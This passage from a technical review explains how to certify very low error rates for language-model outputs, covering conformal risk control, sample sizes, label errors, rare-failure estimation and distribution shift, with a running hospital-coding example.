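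On the commonsense questions, *COIN* kept 85% of the right answers, compared with 49% for conformal alignment. But Wang, Duan and colleagues gave a method zero for every trial in which its observed error rate exceeded the target. This scoring counts against conformal alignment, which controls errors only on average and so can exceed the target in many trials without breaking its guarantee.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this kind of guarantee to models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system declines to judge. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on chatbot answers, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it judged every pair. The combined system judged almost 80% of the pairs and guaranteed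 more than 80% agreement on those, even with cheap models such as Mistral-7B among its judges. A hospital could likewise send uncertain notes to a stronger model before sending them to a person.

Linear expectation constraints try to accept more answers by aiming for control on average. *LEC* (2025) uses the fact that the accepted error rate is at most α exactly when

P(accepted and wrong) − α × P(accepted) ≤ 0.

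On the calibration cases, each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α to a running total and each accepted right answer subtracts α. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower, or equivalently (w + 1) / m ≤ α, where m is the number of accepted answers and w is the number of those that are wrong. At a 20% target, five accepted answers with no errors satisfy the rule, whereas a Clopper–Pearson test with a 5% allowance needs 14. In the earlier example, the rule would choose 0.85 and accept 600 cases.

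### A counterexample and its repair

The *LEC* rule doesn't always deliver even the average it aims for. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) gives a counterexample. A hypothetical model's uncertainty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its answers are wrong only when the uncertainty is between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 20%, the error rate among accepted answers was 20.8%, calculated by adding up the results for all 3,276 ways the cases can be distributed among the four resulting uncertainty ranges.

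The excess is small, but it disproves the claim that the rule always keeps the average at or below the target. The rule picks a threshold partly because the calibration cases near it happened to be right. New cases had no influence on that choice, so the error rate among them can be higher. The standard proof for conformal risk control rules this out for monotone losses, but the running total in *LEC* goes up and down as the threshold changes, so the proof does not apply.

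The repair starts from a threshold that separate labelled data have shown to be below the target by some margin. It then loosens the threshold past a limited number of calibration cases, h. The margin η is the acceptance rate at the starting threshold multiplied by the gap between the target and the error rate there. In the less cautious of the two versions, called SC-D, η must be large enough to cover the added cases even if all of them are wrong. With n calibration cases, this means roughly

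(1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1)η.

Suppose the target error rate is 20% and the starting threshold accepts half of all cases with an error rate of 8%. Then η is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, and with 1,000 calibration cases the method can loosen the threshold past at most 75 more cases. The hospital would gain almost nothing from this method. If its starting threshold accepted 60% of notes with an error rate of 0.05%, η would be only 0.0003. Even with 10,000 calibration notes, the full formula would let the threshold move past only one more note.

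The table shows results for the 20% target, with the acceptance rate first and the observed error rate second.

| Test and model | *LEC* | Starting threshold | SC-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 99.8%, 9.3% | 84.5%, 3.6% | 97.7%, 8.3% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
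| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

*LEC* kept the error rate close to the target or well below it on these tests, so the flaw may rarely matter much on average. The bigger problem for a hospital with a single calibration set is that the rule aims to control the error rate only on average across calibration sets.

The repaired guarantee still holds only on average over the calibration sets used to choose the final threshold, and its failure allowance covers only the check on the starting threshold. Learn then Test limits the error rate at the threshold the operator will use, and it accepted more answers than SC-D in 51 of 60 comparisons. Operators therefore currently have little reason to choose the repaired method.

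### What 716 attempts at certification achieved

Kotte tested how often certification succeeds, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and up to six confidence scores. The models picked out names in text, answered factual questions, took multiple-choice tests and filled in the fields of structured records. With target error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, there were 716 configurations in total. Each used 60% of the data for calibration and set δ to 10%.

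In two of the tasks, an answer lists several names or fields and can be partly right, so the "error rate" is an average loss between 0 and 1. Clopper–Pearson bounds work only for answers that are either right or wrong, so Kotte compared three other bounds.

The Hoeffding bound adds the same allowance, √(log(2/δ) / 2m), to the observed error rate however low that rate is, so it needs far more data than necessary at strict targets. With δ at 10%, the hospital would need about 1.5 million accepted notes without an error to certify an error rate of at most 0.1%, compared with about 2,300 using Clopper–Pearson. The Bernstein bound adds a smaller allowance when the losses vary little.

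The third method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and, for each accepted case, bets that the error rate is below α. When α is 10%, the largest permitted bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 after a right answer and by 0.55 after a wrong one. The threshold passes if the money reaches 1 / δ, which is $10 here. If the true error rate is above α, the bets lose money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%.

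| | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, of 716 | 51 (7.1%) | 72 (10.1%) | 80 (11.2%) |
| Certified, of 88 with low variance in the losses | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Certified, of 628 with higher variance | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Missed on test data, over five data splits | 1 of 261 | 1 of 361 | 1 of 409 |

The certificates had far fewer misses than the 10% allowed. The main problem was obtaining one. Kotte attributes most failures to base error rates far above the targets. These base rates averaged 46% for names, 62% for factual questions and 42% for multiple choice. At such rates, any method must decline a large share of cases, and these scores ranked errors too poorly to identify which cases to decline. The best score for each of the seven datasets in these tasks had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82. Combining scores did not certify any configuration that individual scores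 had failed to certify.

The design of the scan may also explain some of the failures. The scan begins at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration cases. With only 20 cases, all three bounds stay above 20% even if every answer is right, so a configuration that starts with such a small group fails immediately, however good its looser thresholds are.

Looser targets helped only somewhat. At a target of 40%, the Hoeffding bound certified the most combinations of model, dataset and score, 57 of 179.

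Most of the successes came from structured records, where the average base error rate was only 3% and the models could often meet the target without declining anything. The hospital's problem is very different, because it needs to find a group of notes with a 0.1% error rate in the output of a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

Kotte also tried three ordinary thresholds, tuned on the calibration data without a guarantee. They missed the 10% target in 7.5% to 12.5% of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, while declining 85% to 87% of cases. A guarantee with δ at 10% would permit about as many misses. The certified methods missed less often and declined fewer cases, but Kotte scored them only on the configurations they certified, which were mostly easy.

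Results are much worse in an appendix table labelled as coming from the original run, where more than a third of the entries in which the system accepted any answers exceeded their target error rate on test data. Kotte notes that an earlier version of the program searched all the thresholds without stopping at the first failure and had a flaw in its betting rule. If the table comes from that version, it suggests that such mistakes can cause many targets to be missed, although some of the accepted groups were very small.

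Kotte's strictest target, 5%, is fifty times the hospital's. Wang, Ye and colleagues also went down to 5%, Salem and colleagues mainly used 10%, and Wang, Duan and colleagues describe 15% as a low risk level. Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed a stricter 2% in 2017, for photographs. None of these results covers a target of 1% or below. The same procedures remain valid at those targets but need many more labelled cases.

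### Groups that an overall guarantee can hide

Like set coverage, a certified error rate is an average over cases, so some groups can have a much higher error rate. The target allows 80 errors in 80,000 accepted notes. If all 80 fell among 1,000 notes from intensive care, 8% of that unit's accepted codes would be wrong.

In July 2026, Salem and colleagues proposed a method that certifies the error rate among accepted answers within groups of cases as well as overall. The operator arranges the cases in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within each subject. Each group gets its own threshold and Clopper–Pearson test, with δ divided by the number of groups. The method first checks a new question against the threshold of the smallest certified group it belongs to. If the question fails there, it can still pass at a broader level.

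The broader levels apply only to questions that the smaller groups left undecided, and these tend to be harder than average. The method therefore calibrates each broader threshold on those questions alone.

Salem and colleagues tested this on 1,172 school science questions over 500 random splits, with a target error rate of 10% and a 5% allowed chance of exceeding it. The dataset has no subject labels, so they grouped the questions by three levels of difficulty. Each cell gives the result for one overall threshold, then for the group-wise method.

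| Model | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate | Trials that missed the overall target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9%, 47.8% | 7.0%, 1.8% | 11.0%, 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5%, 47.5% | 6.7%, 2.0% | 9.0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4%, 8.4% | 5.4%, 2.5% | 9.4%, 3.0% |

The group-wise method accepted 37 percentage points fewer of Qwen's answers and 22 points fewer of Llama's. Dividing δ among the groups caused about 11 of Qwen's 37 points, and calibrating on leftover questions caused most of the rest. The overall error rates were far below 10%, so an operator who cares only about the overall rate would give up many acceptable answers by using this method.

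The version in the table uses the same labelled questions to set the thresholds of the smaller and the broader groups, which slightly weakens the guarantee. A version that splits the questions between levels has the full guarantee, but in a similar test the share of answers it accepted was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points lower.

A further experiment shows how much the overall threshold depended on easy questions. The calibration set contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. The overall threshold missed its target in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while separate thresholds for each difficulty level never missed for either model.

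Salem and colleagues first sorted the questions by the same confidence score they used for the thresholds, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they sorted them by another model's score, the single threshold still missed in 31% to 39% of trials across the three models, and the separate thresholds missed in 2% to 7%.

The hospital could certify each department this way, but if it divided a 5% allowance among 20 departments, each would need at least about 6,000 accepted notes without an error, up from about 3,000. Some groups may never get a certificate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* found that, with 500 labels per language, one system, Perplexity Decider, got a certificate for English in every data split but for Khmer in only 12% of them. In the other splits, every Khmer request would have gone to a person.

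## How many labelled cases a low error rate takes to prove

The figure of about 3,000 error-free notes for a 0.1% target comes from a short calculation. Suppose the true accepted error rate is exactly α and the labelled notes are independent random draws from the accepted ones. The chance of seeing no errors in n of them is (1 − α)^n. Zero errors is therefore strong enough evidence when

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

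Lonkar proves this formula and gives the usual approximation that n is about 3 / α at 95% confidence. Proving an error rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many cases.

| Target error rate | Accepted cases, no errors | Accepted cases, one error | Random cases to label if 80% are accepted | If 20% are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | 374 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 3,744 | 14,975 |
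| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 37,445 | 149,780 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 374,465 | 1,497,860 |

The last two columns assume no errors. One error raises the number of cases required by 58%, because the sample must be large enough that a system at the target rate would make at most one error only 5% of the time.

The hospital has to choose its sample size before it sees any results. Suppose instead that it labels 2,995 accepted notes and passes the system if it finds no errors, but if it finds one, it continues to 4,742 notes and passes the system if it finds no more. A system whose error rate is exactly 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this problem with bounds that hold at every sample size at once, which require somewhat more data.

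These sizes are also minimums, and a good system can easily fail a test that small. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 2,995 notes. The chance is 74% if the true rate is a tenth of the target. The hospital would have to label about 19,400 accepted notes and allow up to 12 errors to give a system at half the target about an 80% chance of passing.

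### What the labelling would cost the hospital

Only accepted cases count toward the requirement. If the hospital labels notes at random and the threshold accepts 20% of them, four out of five labels do not count. A scan from strict to loose thresholds also needs 2,995 labelled notes above its strictest threshold. The hospital can avoid labelling rejected notes by fixing one threshold in advance, scoring unlabelled notes, and labelling only those above it.

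At 80% acceptance, proving the 0.1% target requires labelling 3,744 randomly chosen notes. At $5 each, that costs about $19,000. If a coder needs five minutes per note, the labelling takes 312 hours, or about eight weeks of work for one person. Accepting 80,000 notes a month would save $400,000 a month in reviews, so at this target the labelling costs much less than one month's savings.

Proving an error rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 years of one coder's time, cost $1.9 million, and use almost four months of notes. Certifying 20 departments separately at 0.1%, as described earlier, would take about 120,000 accepted notes, or 6,000 per department. A department with 80 accepted notes a month would need more than six years to collect that many.

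These calculations assume that the notes are independent. Lonkar warns that treating pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier's template, as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. The standard rough correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With ten notes per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the hospital would need about 5,700 accepted notes instead of 2,995.

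### When the answer key is wrong

If 0.5% of the reference codes are wrong, a model that made no errors would still disagree with about 15 of 2,995 reference codes, for an apparent error rate five times the 0.1% target. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would disagree with about 18, and only 3 of those would be its own mistakes, so the number of disagreements can't establish a 0.1% error rate.

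Having an expert re-examine the 18 disagreements takes little work and removes most of the problem. But it misses notes where the model and the reference give the same wrong code. If the model repeats a fifth of the wrong reference codes, those shared mistakes alone amount to 0.1% of notes, and the hospital would count them all as correct.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which re-examined the labels of a language benchmark, suggests also checking a random sample of cases that nobody flagged. This would reveal large problems. But to show that shared mistakes affect fewer than 0.05% of notes, the hospital would have to re-examine about 5,990 notes, twice as many as in its original sample, and find no such mistakes. It is better off getting good labels from the start. Lonkar recommends having two people label each critical field independently, having a third party settle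 disagreements, and recording ambiguous cases as ambiguous. This at least doubles the labour.

Published benchmarks give an idea of how common wrong labels are. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues sampled questions from 15 benchmarks widely considered solved. They gave each question to several leading models of January 2025 and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

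For most of the 15 benchmarks, flawed questions or labels explained more than half of the apparent model failures. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the paper's table lists 27 of 300 questions as flawed, or 9%, though its text gives 5%. These counts are lower bounds, because the method misses any flawed question on which every model agrees with the answer key.

On most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model still made real mistakes. Several did not identify "it" as the coffee when someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Platinum benchmarks made such mistakes visible, but they were too small to measure rare ones. Even a perfect score on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions would only have shown that a model's error rate was below about 1.1%.

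Estimates of label error vary a lot with how carefully people check the labels. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 GSM8K problems against the answers of OpenAI's o3 and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% in total. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Epoch AI, the organization behind the set, later addressed errors in 42% of problems in a June 2026 update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

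As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors come from mistakes in the answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of 152 audited failures were due to a faulty question, reference answer or grading program. In one case the program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6·P/18. The auditors didn't look at answers marked right on those three benchmarks, so they could only find mistakes that made the model look worse.

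In the word-sense study, experts changed 211 labels. GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers from the changes and lost 5.

AI judges can help find cases to re-examine, but they aren't a substitute for experts. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found.

Benchmarks of scanned documents, which are closer to the hospital's work, have problems beyond wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a well-known benchmark for sorting such documents and found that about 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could recall the answer. Switching the program that reads the text changed accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, while successive versions of one leading model differed by less than 1 point. A hospital that wants to detect a difference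 of 0.1 points has to test the exact pipeline it will use, on notes that nobody used to build it.

### Measuring five nines with fewer runs

If a computer can generate cases and mark the answers, labels are free and the expense is running the model. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to reduce that expense. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

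One study turned nine GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one, the model must work out how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, given the total and two fractions. The researchers filled in the blanks to make about 100,000 problems per template and used a formula to calculate each correct answer. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each problem between 4 and 24 times, and a problem counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

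Failures were concentrated on particular inputs. In the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems where the second fraction was 2/7. It would correctly reduce a problem to 84 × 2/7 and then write 12 instead of 24. In the recipe template, 86% of Qwen's failures came from problems where the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. In those problems, Qwen tended to convert the cup of water into teaspoons unnecessarily.

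The researchers used this pattern to find failures faster with the cross-entropy method, an established technique for studying rare events. They started by drawing all values equally often. After each of ten rounds, they raised the probability of values that had appeared in failed problems. They always mixed in some draws from the original distribution so that no kind of problem disappeared from the test.

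A sample full of hard problems would exaggerate the failure rate, so the final step, importance sampling, gives each failure a weight of

(its probability under ordinary sampling) / (its probability under the new sampling).

The juggling template has 31 possible second fractions, so 2/7 appears in 1 problem out of 31. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model fails on 1% of the problems with 2/7 and never on the others, for a true failure rate of 0.032%. A thousand ordinary draws would probably contain no failures. If the new sampling uses 2/7 half the time, a thousand draws would contain about five. Each failure has a weight of (1/31) / (1/2), or about 0.065, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.065 / 1,000, or 0.032%, which matches the true rate.

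This method's best result by far was for Gemini on a template about harvesting fruit, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. The largest reduction was about 17 times for Qwen and about 7 times for gpt-oss-20b, and on some templates there was hardly any. The method did worst where failures were common and spread out. Each run counts as one problem, so a majority vote of 16 still requires 16 answers per run.

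The table gives failure rates for some of the combinations, with the number of votes in brackets.

| Model and template | Fewest votes | More votes | Most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, fish | 0.0522% (8) | 0.0254% (16) | 0.0170% (24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fish | 0.274% (4) | 0.0718% (8) | 0.0328% (16) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish | 0.150% (4) | 0.0898% (8) | 0.0614% (16) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fruit | 0.440% (4) | 0.350% (8) | 0.308% (16) |
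| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dice | 12.5% (4) | 9.1% (8) | 7.2% (16) |

With 16 votes, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate on the fish template, yet Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. An ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions couldn't have shown this difference. Voting helped a great deal when mistakes varied between answers, but it helped Qwen much less on the fruit template, where quadrupling the votes removed less than a third of the failures. With more votes, the remaining failures were more concentrated on particular inputs, which fits the earlier evidence that resampling doesn't remove the confident errors a model repeats most consistently.

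None of the estimated rates reached five nines. Ten combinations of model and template had no failures with eight votes, and the paper puts their failure rates below 0.00053%. That limit is probably too low. To save computing time, the researchers stored 16 to 40 answers per problem and drew votes from those, but the limit treats a million draws as a million fresh runs. The other estimates use the same method, so their narrow margins of error describe the stored answers better than the models' future behavior. The models were also small, so we can infer little from these rates about today's frontier models.

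### Without a generator or an answer key

The hospital can't use this study's method because it can't generate realistic clinical notes with known probabilities and has no formula for the right code. It could write templates with blanks for age, symptoms and drugs, but that would give a failure rate only for templated notes. To convert that to a rate for real notes, it would need to know how often each combination of details occurs in practice, including details the templates leave out.

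The search also uses labels. The smallest version in the study drew 500 problems in each of ten rounds, or 5,000 in total. If experts had to mark the answers, that would be more than the 2,995 labels needed to certify a 0.1% error rate directly. Certifying 0.001% directly takes almost 300,000 labels, so the search could need far fewer, but only if failures on clinical notes are as concentrated as failures on arithmetic, which nobody has shown.

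The finding that failures are concentrated in certain inputs may be more useful to the hospital than the estimate. If templated tests show that the model keeps miscoding one drug or one type of fracture, the hospital can send all such notes to people. The researchers also suggest adding safeguards or further training for the inputs that cause failures.

Other methods look for rare failures in the model's outputs instead of its inputs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model trained further to avoid some failure, such as writing code that leaks information about a password. They compare its token probabilities before and after that training, then reverse and exaggerate the change until the failure is common enough to measure. They use about 1,000 labelled outputs to estimate how quickly the failure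 rate falls as they reduce the exaggeration, then extend that trend to the real model.

This method gave estimates for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. That is good accuracy for so few labels, but an estimate of 0.05% that could be off by a factor of three doesn't establish a rate below 0.1%. The method also requires full token probabilities from two versions of the model. It measures how often a failure occurs on given prompts, whereas the hospital needs the rate across all its patients.

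Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They pause generation at intervals, use the model's internal activations to judge which partial outputs seem to be heading for the failure, and devote more of the remaining runs to those outputs. A customer of a closed model can't use this method either.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest failures, so its estimate of their probability is zero. An operator could easily mistake that estimate for evidence of safety.

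### Audits and partial proofs

Stratified auditing means dividing cases into groups, labelling a larger fraction of the risky ones, and weighting each group's error rate by its share of real cases. In the earlier example, 75,000 accepted notes have a 1 in 2,500 chance of error and another 5,000 have a 1 in 100 chance. With the best split of labels between the two groups, a stratified audit would need about 38% fewer labels than random sampling to estimate the overall error rate with the same precision.

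The saving is limited because the safe-looking group makes up 94% of accepted notes, and showing that its error rate is below 0.1% still takes almost 3,000 labelled notes with no errors. Lonkar's version assumes that the operator knows each group's share in deployment and each case's probability of being sampled. Guessing wrongly about which group is risky wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate.

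Work that people already do can be a cheaper source of labels. Lonkar recommends starting a new system in shadow mode, where its outputs have no effect. The hospital's coders would continue to code all 100,000 notes, and after a month the hospital would have human codes for the 80,000 notes that the system would have accepted. If the coders are wrong 0.5% of the time and the model 0.05%, they would disagree on roughly 440 notes, which would cost about $2,200 to re-examine at the ordinary rate. If 40 of those were model errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.065%, well within the target.

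This method uses 80,000 cases but requires only a few hundred reviews. It assumes that the coders don't see the model's answer first, and that the coders and the model rarely make the same mistake.

Once the system is live, people stop coding the accepted notes, so those notes no longer come with free labels. Auditing a random 1% of them would provide 800 labels a month. At that rate, showing again that the error rate is below 0.1% would take almost four months, even if the audit found no errors. Combining those months assumes that the error rate stayed the same. The audited notes must also be chosen at random from the accepted ones. Complaints and rejected insurance claims are useful warnings, but they miss errors that nobody notices.

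Proof can remove part of the problem altogether. Ray and Thakkar study ordinary programs and consider a target of one failure in a billion. Testing alone would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof covers all but a share w of the inputs that occur in practice, only the rest needs testing, and the number of runs falls to about

3w / α.

If a proof covered all but 0.1% of inputs, 3 million runs would be enough. These figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that the distribution of inputs is known and that the program always gives the same output for the same input.

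No one can prove in this way that a language model codes a whole class of notes correctly. The hospital could still apply the same arithmetic if a separate program could fully verify some of the answers. If the program verified 60% of accepted notes, the remaining 40% could have an error rate of up to 0.25%, and about 1,200 clean labels from that group would be enough. But most of the outside checks described earlier catch only some kinds of error, so they couldn't fully verify an answer.

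## What happens when deployment differs from calibration

A certificate applies to the population of notes from which the hospital drew its labelled sample. If the notes, the correct codes or the way the model produces its scores change later, the error rate can rise above the certified limit. Researchers call such a change distribution shift, and even a small shift can make the error rate exceed a very low limit.

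Suppose 95% of the accepted notes are easy, with an error rate of 0.05%, and 5% are hard, with an error rate of 1%. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0975%,

which just meets the 0.1% target. Then a specialist clinic joins the hospital group, and the share of hard notes rises to 30%. The model codes each kind of note exactly as well as before, but the overall error rate is now about 0.34%. Among 80,000 accepted notes, that means 268 wrong codes a month instead of 78. The hospital would have missed its target as soon as the hard share passed 5.3%.

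With a target of 10%, the same increase of about 0.24 percentage points would hardly matter. With a target of 0.1%, a new kind of note that the model always gets wrong would use up all the allowed errors if it made up only 1 in 1,000 accepted notes. A better score could prevent this by putting such notes below the threshold, but a score learned or tested on the old notes may not do that for new kinds.

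### New subjects

In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues used psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B, then applied it to 13 other subjects. The prediction sets were supposed to miss the right answer at most 28% of the time, but they exceeded that limit in most subjects and missed 83% of the time in mathematics.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models more systematically. They calibrated on each of 17 MMLU subjects and tested on each of the others, for 272 pairs. The target was 90% set coverage. Every model fell well short of that on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half of all pairs.

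Wang and colleagues propose declining questions that look unlike the calibration set. For each new question, they measure how spread out the model's possible answers are and count how many of the n calibration questions were at least as uncertain. The system declines if

(1 + that number) / (n + 1)

is very small. With this filter, the miss rate in mathematics fell from 83% to 15% of the questions that remained. But the filter only catches questions on which the model is unusually *uncertain*. If the model confidently assigns a familiar code to a disease it has never met, its uncertainty is low, and the note passes.

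### Rare diseases and unfamiliar cultures

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, asked language models to rank possible diseases for 2,000 patients, given a list of findings from each patient's record. 939 of the patients had an ultra-rare disease, one that affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000. Seven of the eight small open models ranked the right disease first in 33% to 41% of the less rare cases, but none of the eight did so in more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases. The best language model in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on, fell from 49.5% on the less rare cases to 22.4% on the ultra-rare ones.

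When accuracy is this low, a confidence score can't help much. If 4.6% of the answers are right and the operator accepts the top tenth, at most 46% of the accepted answers can be right, even with a perfect ranking. Confidence scores from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked its answers on ultra-rare diseases well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But among the 16% of answers with the highest scores, only 16% were right.

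The size of the drop depends on which diseases are in the sample. One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounted for about a third of the less rare cases. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. That was still two to six times their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases. A hospital's measured accuracy may also depend heavily on a few common diagnoses.

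Jiang and colleagues also found that conformal calibration did not achieve its guaranteed error rate on diseases absent from the calibration data, and any hospital will eventually see such diseases.

Changes in record-keeping can also affect a score. The researchers built a program that compares a patient's findings with published disease profiles, and they accepted its answer when the best match was far ahead of the next. They accepted no answers for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but accepted answers for about a quarter of those with more than fifteen. Yet the program's accuracy was not much lower for patients with one or two findings (19.4%) than for those with eight to eleven (24.0%). At a clinic that writes shorter notes, the acceptance rate could therefore fall sharply even if accuracy hardly changed.

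Unfamiliar cultures cause a similar problem. The *MSQA* tests used questions from local sources in 11 language groups. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. The calibration error was 34 points for GPT-5.2, the best calibrated model, and 39 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate. The question writers reviewed, and sometimes replaced, questions that three strong models usually answered correctly, so ordinary questions about the same cultures would probably produce smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy. Still, an operator can't assume that a 90% threshold tested on familiar questions will work on questions about unfamiliar cultures.

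### The same cases with different scores

The scores can also shift when the cases stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings that operators often adjust to save memory or suit a service. The first, quantization, stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. The second, temperature, works like the T in temperature scaling, so a value below 1 pushes probability toward the leading option.

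Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a probability of 0.60 to a wrong code, 0.30 to the right one and 0.10 to a third. A conformal threshold that keeps every code with at least 0.25 includes the right one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the same threshold keeps only the first code, which is wrong. A threshold on a single answer can fail in a similar way. With two options, a score of 0.90 at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.988 at 0.5, so an answer that the hospital chose a threshold of 0.98 to exclude would now pass.

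Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of settings. They always deployed the models with 4-bit storage and a temperature of 0.5, but calibrated them with either those settings or one of the other 11 combinations. The target for set coverage was 90%. The table gives the averages over the eight models for three of the four tests.

| Test | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
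|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth test, in which models choose an action on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, where models sort encyclopedia entries into categories, some models had almost normal coverage under the same changes that caused large drops in others. No simple ordering of the settings predicted how bad a mismatch would be. The averages combine changes in temperature with changes in quantization, so they don't show how much harm quantization alone does.

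This kind of shift is the easiest to avoid, because the operator can often control it. The hospital can fix the model version, the prompt and the settings before it labels any notes, and treat any later change as creating a new system that needs a new certificate. A customer of a closed model can do this only as far as the provider allows.

Other agents can also change the scores. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that set coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw other agents unanimously give a wrong answer. If the hospital's system will receive another model's suggestions in use, calibration should include them too.

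### Reweighting the labelled cases

If the mixture of cases has changed, the operator may still be able to use the old labels by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the new ones. Each labelled case gets the weight

(how common such cases are now) / (how common they were in the calibration set).

In the hospital example, hard notes rose from 5% to 30% of all notes, so each labelled hard note gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. Each labelled easy note gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The method then finds the conformal threshold as before, but adds up weights instead of counting cases.

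For free text, nobody knows how common each kind of case is, so Lin and colleagues estimate it. They convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives a calibration question a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. This method requires a batch of new questions but not their answers.

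The weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets somewhat larger. It helped most on the pairs of subjects where ordinary calibration had fallen furthest short, and changed little where ordinary calibration already worked. Coverage for some pairs was still below 90%.

Weighting works only if the model's scores behave the same way on similar cases before and after the shift. It can correct for a larger share of sepsis notes, but not for a revised rule about how to code sepsis or a new temperature setting. It also can't help with a disease that has no labelled examples, because there are no examples to weight more heavily.

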